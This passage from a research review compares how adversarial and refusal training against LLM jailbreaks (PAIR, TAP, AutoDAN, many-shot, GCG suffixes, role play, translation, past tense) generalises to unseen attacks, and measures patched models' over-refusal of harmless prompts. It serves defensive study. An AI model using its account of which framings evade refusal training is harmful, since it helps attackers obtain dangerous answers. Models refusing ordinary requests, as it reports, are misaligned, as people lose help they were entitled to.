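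| PAIR | JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.565 (−20%) | 0.195 (−72%) |
| TAP | BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.310 (−46%) | 0.522 (−9%) |
| TAP | JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.229 (−54%) | 0.434 (−13%) |
| AutoDAN | BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.304 (−51%) | 0.539 (−13%) |
| AutoDAN | JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.128 (−75%) | 0.375 (−26%) |
| Persuasion | BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.241 (−49%) | 0.477 (+1%) |
| Persuasion | JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.298 (−54%) | 0.593 (−8%) |
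| Translation | BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.079 (−13%) | 0.081 (−11%) |
| Translation | JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.115 (+188%) | 0.124 (+210%) |
| Average | Both | 0.479 | 0.272 (−43.2%) | 0.342 (−28.6%) |

The average score fell by 43.2% for the model trained on the attacker's rewrites and by 28.6% for the PAIR-trained model. Markasserithodi and colleagues write that the PAIR-trained model "collapses" on families unlike PAIR. The 28.6% average obscures this because it includes PAIR itself, which supplied more than three quarters of the total improvement. Without the two PAIR rows, the PAIR-trained model's average score fell by only about 9%, while the other model's fell by about 51%, a much wider gap than in the overall averages.

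On most of the other attacks, the model gained little protection, and many of the changes are small enough to be chance with 100 requests per row. "Collapses" is still too strong, because it suggests that the model lost protection. The failure on TAP is surprising. TAP is closely related to PAIR, yet training on PAIR helped less against TAP than against AutoDAN.

The other model, trained on the attacker's rewrites, also made its smallest clear gains on PAIR. On JailbreakBench it refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after training, so its score improved only because its answers became less useful to an attacker. Markasserithodi and colleagues point out that PAIR adapts to each refusal, while their training used single prompts. That can't fully explain the small gains, because training on PAIR's own prompts cut its score by 87% and 72%.

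The same model gave no harmful answers to a stored set of PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench, according to that benchmark's judge. But when PAIR was run directly against the model, the model answered 89% of the requests in some form. The two tests used different judges, and the researchers do not report how the untrained model did on the stored prompts. Still, a developer who relied only on the stored set would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to PAIR.

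Both models refused fewer translated JailbreakBench requests after training. In the model trained on the attacker's rewrites, the refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%. The average score remained low, at 0.115, mainly because the model still refused most requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues cite this average in calling the extra content negligible, but the answered requests scored about 0.5 on average, the same as before, and their number rose from 8 to 23 in 100. The number rose by almost the same amount in the PAIR-trained model, which suggests that the shared training procedure caused the increase, not the attacks used as examples.

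The comparison does not show why the attacker's rewrites worked better. Markasserithodi and colleagues credit the attacker's freedom to discover basic strategies that many jailbreaks share. They tried to rule out the simpler explanation that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would work as well, but PAIR prompts alone are a poor test of it because they come from a single family. A mixture of human-written jailbreaks with as many examples and as much variety as the rewrites would have been a better comparison.

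One appendix lists JailbreakBench among the sources of the attacker's training requests, but another lists only BeaverTails. If the first is correct, the model may have already seen some of the JailbreakBench test requests. The reductions on BeaverTails were nearly as large, so this would not overturn the main result.

### Training on plain harmful requests alone

The past-tense experiment had no comparison model trained on refusals of direct requests. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with a different training method and other attacks. Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words into the processing of the current one, and learns when to strengthen or weaken their output.

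The researchers used only 30 training examples, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. In separate runs, the harmful examples were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG prompts, or an equal mixture of all three. They tested five models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters on 2,115 new harmful prompts, divided equally among nine types. The table shows the average percentage of prompts that the models rejected, according to the WildGuard classifier.

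| Harmful training examples | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | All nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 70 | 49 | 71.2 |
| Plain requests only | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96.4 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98.3 |
| GCG only | 94 | 98 | 92 | 97.2 |
| All three | 89 | 98 | 92 | 96.6 |

Training on 15 plain requests did almost as well as training on all three kinds. The 15 requests included no jailbreaks, yet the models' rejection rate for PAIR prompts rose from 49% to 94%. The share of harmless requests they helped with fell only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.5%. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can learn to resist an attack without training on examples of it.

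The nine attack types behind the overall averages are less varied than they appear. Six are optimised strings of the same general sort as GCG, and one is the plain harmful request. Some models already rejected most of the string attacks. The columns for human-written jailbreaks and PAIR are more informative, and they also show large gains. But the test included no translations, ciphers or changes of tense.

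Nobody had tailored the prompts behind these figures to the trained models. Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against models trained on 15 plain requests. The average rejection rate was 89% for GCG and 82% for PAIR, compared with 70% and 49% for the untrained models. Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its apparent protection against PAIR. It had rejected 98% of the ready-made PAIR prompts but rejected only 78% when PAIR could adapt to its refusals, compared with 71% before training.

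### From English to other languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether training a model in English to avoid toxic text, rather than to refuse requests, carries over to other languages. They used direct preference optimisation on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models prompts, in 17 languages, that tend to draw out abusive or obscene text.

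Li and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and checked whether at least one was toxic. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. It fell proportionally less for the larger models, from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23 8B. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained less than 2% of the larger models' parameters.

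The protection spread better to some languages than others. For each language, Li and colleagues measured how often they could identify a sentence's English translation from mGPT's internal representation of the sentence. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages that scored higher on this measure, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

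They also found a likely mechanism. Some of mGPT's units promote toxic words in several languages at once, and training in English made these units less active in every language examined. Manually reducing the activity of 36 of these units, out of about 197,000 in the model, lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

Learning to avoid toxic words transfers between languages more easily than learning to refuse harmful requests. A model can avoid toxic words by suppressing certain kinds of output, but to refuse a harmful request it has to recognise what the user wants, and dangerous instructions may contain no offensive words. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly, even to Chinese. They also left out languages with very little online text, because their toxicity scorer did not support them. Those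 are the languages in which the CHASE models got worse on JailbreakBench.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count successes. The 98% figure for R2D2 counts a request as broken if any of 20 rewordings works, while the 96.4% rejection rate for models trained on plain requests is based on one answer to each prompt. If each attempt independently had the remaining 3.6% chance of success on every prompt, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed about 52% of the time. That calculation rests on strong assumptions, but it shows that the two results are closer than they look. The counting method cannot explain the gap between the two CHASE models, since both were tested the same way.

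The training method also matters. Obidov and colleagues gave the same 30 examples, drawn from all three kinds of harmful prompt, to several methods. On DeepSeek-7B, their own method raised the overall rejection rate from 61.7% to 92.1%. The method of Park and colleagues, which also adjusts attention heads, raised it only to 62.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.2%, but the model then helped with only 13.6% of harmless requests, so its resistance to unseen attacks came mostly from refusing requests in general.

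Ordinary fine-tuning did much better on Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the five models. It raised the rejection rate from 85.8% to 99.0%, and the model still helped with 96.4% of ordinary requests. But the model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 2.8% to 18.4%. So the protection from ordinary fine-tuning can extend to unseen attacks without making a model useless, at least on one fairly large model.

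The AttentionSwitch method may transfer well because it learns only about 10,000 numbers, which leaves limited room to memorise what a particular attack looks like. It may be easier to reduce training errors by strengthening the model's existing tendency to refuse. Before training, four of the five models rejected more than 90% of plain harmful requests, and the fifth rejected 69%. Obidov and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why plain requests worked as training examples. It would also suggest that the method would help less with a model that never learned to refuse properly.

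The similarity between training and test attacks must matter too, but the names of attack families are a poor guide to it. The CHASE attacker relied heavily on fiction and role play, and the defender became wary of harmless prompts in those styles. Many human-written jailbreaks and some automated attacks use the same framings, so an attack with an unfamiliar search method can still produce familiar kinds of prompts. This may have made the five "unseen" families easier to defend against than their different algorithms suggest. Conversely, training on one sentence opening may give no protection against another that looks almost the same to a person.

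Ideally, a developer would measure this similarity before deciding which examples to collect. Li and colleagues did something like this for languages by comparing sentence representations, and their measure accounted for about half of the variation in how well the training transferred. None of the experiments on jailbreak families includes a comparable measure, so for now the only way to find out whether a patch covers another family is to test the patched model on attacks from that family.

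## What more, and more varied, examples add

Most of the patches described so far used small or uniform training sets, such as 394 past-tense refusals, 1,000 unfinished sentences or prompts from PAIR alone. Their protection may have been narrow because there were too few examples or because the examples were too alike. Several experiments have changed the amount or the variety of the training data, although few changed one without the other.

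### More plain refusals

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes of ordinary refusal training. The smaller training set had 800 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The larger had 5,000 and 30,000 from the same two sources. Neither set included refusals of jailbreaks. The researchers started from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, and scored one answer per test prompt.

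The table gives the percentage of prompts that got a harmful answer, first with 800 refusals and then with 5,000. The role-play templates are popular jailbreaks written by people. Self Cipher uses role play and sample dialogue to make the model act as if the conversation were in code.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5 → 3.5 | 11.0 → 1.5 | 30.5 → 8.5 | 17.5 → 2.5 | 7.5 → 2.0 |
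| Role-play templates | 31.5 → 45.5 | 55.0 → 70.0 | 75.5 → 66.5 | 61.5 → 49.5 | 43.5 → 54.0 |
| Self Cipher | 50.0 → 58.0 | 96.5 → 94.5 | 56.0 → 87.5 | 83.0 → 91.5 | 81.0 → 92.0 |
| Past tense | 66 → 50 | 69 → 40 | – | – | – |
| Persuasion | 84 → 92 | 86 → 72 | – | – | – |

With the larger set, every model refused plain requests more reliably, and both Llama models resisted past-tense requests better. But role play succeeded more often on three of the five models, and Self Cipher on four. Some of the changes are small enough to be chance. The persuasion test had only 50 prompts, so the 8B model's rise from 84% to 92% is four extra successes. Gemma's rise from 56% to 87.5% on Self Cipher, which had 200 prompts, is much less likely to be chance.

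The extra refusals may not be what made the models easier to jailbreak, because the number of helpful examples grew even faster, from 2,500 to 30,000, and the share of refusals fell from 24% to 14%. The models also became far more capable. The 8B model's score on a school mathematics test rose from 8% to 63%. A model that follows instructions better will also follow the instructions in a role-play jailbreak better, just as GPT-4 complied with encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. Separating these effects would require a third model, trained on 5,000 refusals and only 2,500 helpful examples.

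Andriushchenko and Flammarion had no comparison model trained on refusals of direct requests, so their experiment left open whether the tense of the examples mattered. The past-tense results here suggest that it did. After training on 5,000 refusals of direct requests, the 8B model still answered half of the past-tense prompts on a single attempt. In the earlier experiment, training on 394 refusals of past-tense requests cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to between 0% and 24%, even with 20 attempts. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

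Wang and colleagues doubt that missing knowledge explains the failures. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the 8B model trained on the larger set, and counted an attack as successful only if all 64 were unsafe. By this standard, which is lenient to the model, role play succeeded on 5% of prompts and the past tense on 20%. They conclude that the model has the knowledge to handle these attacks but that refusal training doesn't make the model use it consistently. This evidence is rather weak, because a model that refused only 5% of the time would still refuse at least once in 64 answers 96% of the time. Occasional refusals also wouldn't stop an attacker who can try 64 times.

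### More kinds of example

For WildJailbreak, variety was the main aim. The researchers behind *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched about 17,000 harmful prompts from real chatbot logs for the tricks that users had tried, and grouped these into 5,688 distinct tactics. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests using random combinations of two to seven tactics. The finished dataset has four kinds of example:

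- 50,050 plain harmful requests, paired with refusals;
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers;
- 82,728 attack-shaped harmful prompts, paired with refusals;
- 78,706 attack-shaped harmless prompts, paired with helpful answers.

To test what each kind contributes, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mix used 50,000 examples of each kind. The first three number columns in the table show attack success rates, and the last shows the percentage of harmless prompts written like attacks that the model refused.

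| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests | Human-written jailbreaks | New WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Attack-shaped only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 2.0 |
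| Attack-shaped harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

Training on plain examples protected the model almost completely against plain requests but left it open to most WildJailbreak attacks. A model trained only on attack-shaped prompts still answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests, though these are surely easier for a person to recognise.

Plain examples had only a weak effect on Llama 2 7B, but in AttentionSwitch, 15 plain requests were enough to protect models against most human-written jailbreaks. The AttentionSwitch models had already learned to refuse, whereas Llama 2 7B was a base model that had to learn refusal from the examples.

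Including attack-shaped harmless prompts in the training data reduced unnecessary refusals and, less predictably, improved protection against human-written jailbreaks. Without them, a model trained on attack-shaped harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless ones, presumably because it had learned to refuse anything shaped like a jailbreak. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded 44.3% of the time after training on attack-shaped harmful prompts alone, and 16.0% of the time when the training included harmless prompts of the same shape. One possible reason is that the model can no longer use a prompt's shape to decide whether to refuse, so it has to learn more about the content, which carries over better to jailbreaks of another shape. The researchers did not test this, and leaving out the harmless examples may also have reduced the total amount of training.

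The test on human-written jailbreaks used prompts from a separate collection, but it probably did not test held-out attack families. WildJailbreak's tactics and the test prompts both came from people trying to jailbreak chatbots, so they likely share many of the same tricks. All the attack prompts were also fixed in advance, so no attacker adapted them to the trained model.

A baseline in the same paper is an example of a narrow patch. The researchers trained another copy of the model on existing public safety data, which included human-written jailbreaks from the same source as those in the test. The success rate of those test jailbreaks fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 67.7% of the time, and plain harmful requests succeeded slightly more often than before. The researchers suspect the cause is poor answers in the public data. Much of that data consists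 of paired answers, and even the better answer in a pair may be a bad one to imitate.

Another experiment varied the amount of WildJailbreak data mixed with 150,000 general examples. Just 2,000 safety examples produced a large improvement, but the model needed up to 60,000, both plain and attack-style, to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. This does not isolate the effect of quantity, because a larger sample also contains more combinations of tactics.

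### Repeated rounds of attack and training

A fixed dataset, however varied, contains no examples of the attacks that still work after training. Repeated rounds of adversarial training can supply them.

Markasserithodi and colleagues ran CHASE for two more rounds after the one described earlier. In each, they retrained the attacker model against the latest defender, then trained the defender on the new successful rewrites. They tested on the same five attack families as before, none of which their attacker had produced. The average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.479 before training to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after the three rounds, a total reduction of 76.0%. Each round removed a smaller share of the remaining score than the one before, with the second removing 40% and the third 29%.

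The first round brought only modest gains against PAIR, but the defender kept improving. It refused 11% of PAIR's JailbreakBench prompts after one round, 31% after two and still only 45% after three. Its resistance to translation fell in the first round and did not recover. After three rounds, it refused 79% of translated JailbreakBench requests, compared with 92% before training. Markasserithodi and colleagues report refusals of harmless requests for the first round only, so some of the later protection may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

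The CHASE attacker got past refusals more often in each round, on 51%, 62% and then 76% of requests, but the answers it obtained became vaguer and less convincing. Its average score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. Markasserithodi and colleagues see this as a sign that the process is converging. On JailbreakBench, however, the attacker's score barely changed between the second and third rounds (0.311 and 0.306), so the process may have settled at a level where the attacker still gets something useful.

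*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a similar contest in which both sides built on earlier work. The attacker began with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers on jailbreaks, including the past-tense paper. It then analysed its failed attacks and proposed new strategies. The defender began as a version of Llama-3-8B already protected by circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal representations. Wang and colleagues trained it to refuse the successful attacks and ran two rounds of the contest.

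The paper's best-known result is a fall in the attacker's success rate from 73% to 7%. The attacker had eight attempts at each of 100 test requests, all new to the defender. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first round of defence training, which cut the same attacker's success rate from 73% to 4%. After more training, the attacker reached 9%, and the second round of defence brought this down to 7%, a difference of two requests. Over the same period, the attacker's success against another defended model, which had not trained on its attacks, rose from 39% to 60%, so the attacker had not become weaker in general.

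These attacks, which the paper calls "unseen", mainly test the defender on new requests and variants, because they came from the same generator that had supplied the defender's training data. Some of the generator's strategies were new, though. Fiction and role play fell from about a quarter of the successful attacks against the original defender to less than 5% against the next one, while neutral technical language and hypothetical questions became more common.

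Wang and colleagues also tested five outside attacks, but before training, three of them never succeeded and a fourth succeeded only 3.75% of the time. Only the fifth, the Simple Adaptive Attack, left much room for improvement. Its success rate fell from 100% to 96% after the first round of training and to 38% after the second. The initial 100% came from a rule-based judge, whereas a language-model judge rated the original defender as resisting most of these attacks. The original defender sometimes produced unreadable text, which judges can misclassify, so part of the improvement may be a switch from garbled replies to recognisable refusals.

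CHASE is therefore the better evidence that repeated rounds help against other attack families. The lifelong-alignment results show that a defender can quickly catch up with a particular attacker, which is useful to a developer only if real attackers resemble that attacker.

### Attacks that grow in length

Attackers can choose the length of some attacks. A patch may stop every version that is the same length as the training examples and still fail against longer ones.

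In *many-shot jailbreaking*, the prompt contains an invented conversation in which an assistant answers many harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. The model tends to continue the pattern. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that this failed completely with five examples on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 but worked consistently with 256. If $P$ is the probability of a particular harmful answer and $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt, the average of $-\log P$ followed a power law:

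$$-\log P = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

A higher value means a less likely answer. $C$ sets the starting point of the curve, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as the prompt grows. $K$ is the floor that the curve approaches. When $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and $\alpha$ is its slope.

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers to attacks containing up to ten examples, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. They also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Both methods made harmful answers less likely when the prompt had few examples, but adding examples still raised that likelihood at largely the same rate.

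A hypothetical curve shows why the slope matters. Suppose $K=0$, $C=4$ and $\alpha=0.5$ before any patch. One patch doubles $C$, and another reduces $\alpha$ to 0.1 without changing $C$. The table gives the chance of the harmful answer after each patch.

| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| Higher starting point | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 61% |
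| Flatter slope | 1.8% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 7.1% | 10% |

Raising the starting point moves every figure one column to the right, so the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same result. On short prompts, this looks far better than flattening the slope. At 256 examples, however, it has mostly failed, while the flatter slope still keeps the attack's chance of success at 10%. With $K=0$, even the flatter curve eventually reaches a high probability, but an attacker would need about a million examples to get back to 37%.

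Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a delay may be enough if the model accepts only short prompts, but point out that an attacker can lower the starting point again by combining the method with another jailbreak. They also leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning might change the slope.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result with longer training examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including normal conversations and attacks with 8 to 65 invented exchanges. On four test sets, two of them from sources not used in training, the slope became much flatter and in most cases disappeared. At the longest length tested on each set, usually 48 exchanges, the fine-tuned model gave almost no inappropriate answers. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

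The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as those in training, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths within their training range and extrapolated beyond it. On one set, where some slope remained, they estimate that the attack would start working again at about 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times the length their set-up allowed, but Anil and colleagues were already describing models that accept 10 million tokens.

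### Short training suffixes against longer ones

In GCG, the attacker also chooses how many tokens to add to the request. Longer strings, called suffixes when they come at the end, give the search more freedom, but training examples that contain them take more computation to produce. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that to resist suffixes of length $M$, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length is proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the developer needs to make the training suffixes only twice as long.

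They prove a version of this for a very simple model, a transformer with one layer and no non-linear steps. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem, and its task is to predict the answer to one more. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and shifts each of their inputs by a limited amount to make the prediction as wrong as possible. After training against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples, the model's expected squared error against $M_{\text{test}}$ of them is at most

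$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each input and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. Only the third term depends on the length of the attack. It stays the same when $M_{\text{test}}$ grows fourfold and $M_{\text{train}}$ doubles, since both the top and the bottom of the fraction grow by a factor of 16.

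The proof assumes that neither length grows faster than $N$, that the permitted shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$, and that training starts from specially chosen weights and runs for an unlimited time. It also replaces the real training objective with an upper bound that is easier to analyse. This setup does not describe a working chatbot, though Fu and colleagues offer it as an analogy.

The guarantee is also weak within its own setting. If $V$ is the total variance of an input, the full theorem's bound is always at least $2V$. A model that ignored the prompt and always predicted zero would have an expected error of only $V/2$, whatever the attacker did. The theorem therefore limits the damage from a long attack but doesn't show that the trained model still predicts well. For a fixed training length, the bound's third term also grows with the square of the attack length, so the theorem doesn't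 guarantee protection against suffixes of every length.

Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to resist GCG, an attack that appends an optimized suffix to a prompt. They trained on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested on suffixes of up to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack's success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including against 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

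For GCG, the success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This supports the claim that longer attacks are harder to resist and that training on longer suffixes helps. It is weaker evidence for the square root, because $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ would also rise with attack length and fall with training length. The pattern was less consistent for other suffix attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ. Two other attacks showed little correlation on most models because the training had already pushed their success rates close to zero.

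Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that do not use suffixes, DeepInception and PAIR. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens or more stopped DeepInception, which relies on nested fiction, on both models they tested. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% with 5-token suffixes and was 55% with 50-token ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 71% to 20% with 5 tokens and was 26% with 50. Training against GCG gave some protection against PAIR, as it had for R2D2, but longer suffixes did not increase that protection.

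## What the added refusals cost harmless requests

Suppose a developer patches a model against harmful requests wrapped in short stories, and every story in the new training data is followed by a refusal. The model could learn to refuse harmful requests in stories, or it could learn to refuse all stories. It would refuse a harmful story in either case, but it would refuse a harmless one only if it had learned to refuse all stories. Researchers therefore test patched models on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

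Adding past-tense attack examples to the fine-tuning data raised over-refusal steeply, but neither study reported testing harmless past-tense questions. Later experiments on role play and similar framings included matching harmless prompts, and some also tested ways to reduce over-refusal.

### Training on the prompts a model finds hardest

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on attacks that had worked on those models. They had each model answer 5,000 attack-style harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, 64 times per prompt. Three judges voted on each answer, and a prompt's difficulty was the share of its 64 answers that at least two judges called harmful.

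For the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never drew a harmful answer, 2,388 sometimes did, and five always did. Gupta and colleagues kept only the 2,388 that sometimes did. The model had nothing to correct on the prompts that never worked, and it had produced no safe answers to train on for the five that always worked. They paired each remaining prompt with one of the model's own safe answers, chosen at random.

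Before training, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 11.5% of WildJailbreak's test attacks in a single attempt at each, but 48% of the 5,000 prompts drew at least one harmful answer in 64 attempts. Many of those prompts had only one answer flagged as harmful, so some of the flags may be judging errors.

Gupta and colleagues built five training sets for each model:

- **Hard** contains the usable attack prompts, with the most difficult first.
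- **Random** contains the same prompts in random order.
- **Control** contains plain harmless prompts with the model's own answers.
- **Hard-Mixed** alternates the Hard prompts, one for one, with attack-shaped harmless prompts and helpful answers.
- **Random-Mixed** does the same with the Random prompts.

They tested each model halfway through its training set. By then, Hard had covered the hardest half of the attack prompts and Random a random half. For the 8B model, the hardest half went down to prompts that had drawn harmful answers only about 9% of the time.

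In the table, "attacks" is the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded. "Shaped" and "plain" are the percentages of harmless prompts refused, with "shaped" covering WildJailbreak's attack-shaped prompts and "plain" covering plain prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix. The mixed sets contain twice as many examples, so they have a separate, longer control.

| Training set | 8B attacks | 8B shaped | 8B plain | 3B attacks | 3B shaped | 3B plain |
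|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Longer control | 13.6 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

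Training on the hard attacks alone cut the attack success rate on the 8B model from 11.5% to 2.1%. But the model then refused 83.8% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, up from 22.4%, and 32.0% of plain harmless prompts, up from 4.5%. The control had a much smaller effect on refusals, so most of the increase came from the attack examples. On the 3B model, the control also cut the attack success rate, from 20.1% to 11.8%, so the attack examples do not account for all of the fall to about 1%.

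Adding the harmless counterparts reversed much of the increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The 8B model trained on Hard-Mixed refused 49.0% of attack-shaped harmless prompts and 14.3% of plain ones, and attacks on it succeeded 5.1% of the time. The model trained on Random-Mixed refused 30.0% of the attack-shaped harmless prompts, about the same as its control. But those test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples. The Random-Mixed model refused 39.8% of attack-shaped harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, compared with 24.2% for the control.

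The models trained on the mixed sets also lost more protection than the WildJailbreak figures suggest. Attacks from WildGuardMix succeeded against the 8B model 3.2% of the time before training, 0.3% after Hard, 2.9% after Hard-Mixed and 4.4% after Random-Mixed. The model had little room to improve on this test, but the mixed sets preserved little or none of the improvement from Hard. These results contradict Gupta and colleagues' statement that the mixed models stayed well below the original models' attack success rates on all three safety tests.

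With harmless counterparts in the mix, training on the hardest half of the attacks left fewer successful attacks than training on a random half (5.1% against 7.9% on the 8B model, and 3.4% against 6.8% on the 3B), but it also caused many more refusals of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier attacks in a random half may teach the model finer distinctions. Alternatively, the hardest prompts may make the model more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, which would explain both differences. Comparing the two at equal levels of over-refusal, perhaps by adding harmless examples to Hard-Mixed, could separate these explanations.

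### What the rates mean for a million prompts

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary requests, so a small rise in over-refusal can affect far more people than a large fall in attack success. Suppose an 8B model receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks and the rest are plain harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues' rates would give these totals:

| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
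|---|---|---|
| Before training | 115 | about 45,000 |
| Hard | 21 | about 320,000 |
| Hard-Mixed | 51 | about 143,000 |

The patch without harmless counterparts stops 94 more attacks than the original model and refuses about 275,000 more harmless prompts. The mixed patch stops 64 more attacks and refuses about 98,000 more harmless prompts. If attacks make up a share $s$ of all prompts, the number of extra wrongful refusals for each extra attack stopped is

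$$\frac{1-s}{s}\times\frac{\text{rise in over-refusal}}{\text{fall in attack success}}.$$

The pure patch causes about 2,900 wrongful refusals for each attack it stops, and the mixed patch about 1,500. Moving from the mixed patch to the pure one adds about 5,900 wrongful refusals for each further attack stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on what the attacks would have achieved. A single answer that helped someone build a weapon could matter more than all the refusals together, if most of them are nuisances like a refused cooking question.

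These benchmark refusal rates are probably higher than the rates in real traffic. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write WildGuardMix's plain harmless prompts either to look unsafe or to discuss sensitive topics safely. A patched model would probably refuse far fewer requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas. But even a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate would mean about 1,000 more wrongful refusals, compared with the 94 attacks stopped. The patch might stop fewer than 94, because attackers can try again after a refusal.

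The share of requests that are attacks matters just as much, and it varies between services. *WildTeaming at Scale* found 7,873 jailbreak prompts in a public log of a million chatbot conversations, or about 0.8%. Its filters could have missed attacks and included prompts that weren't attacks, but if that share were right, the pure patch would wrongly refuse about 370 requests for each attack it stopped, instead of 2,900.

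### Why one model passed one test and failed another

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested their CHASE model for over-refusal after its first round of training. It refused none of 100 requests from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, but properly answered only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless questions. The table breaks down the XSTest result by question type, with 25 questions in each.

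| Type of harmless question | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, violent meaning | 44% |
| Invented discrimination against a real group | 44% |
| Real discrimination against an invented group | 40% |
| Violent verbs with harmless targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
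| Safe contexts, such as games | 8% |

The tests gave different results because the XSTest questions contain much that the model had learned to associate with refusal, while the Alpaca requests contain little. The Alpaca test was also easy for this model because its training data included helpful answers to other Alpaca requests. And with only 100 requests, zero refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3%.

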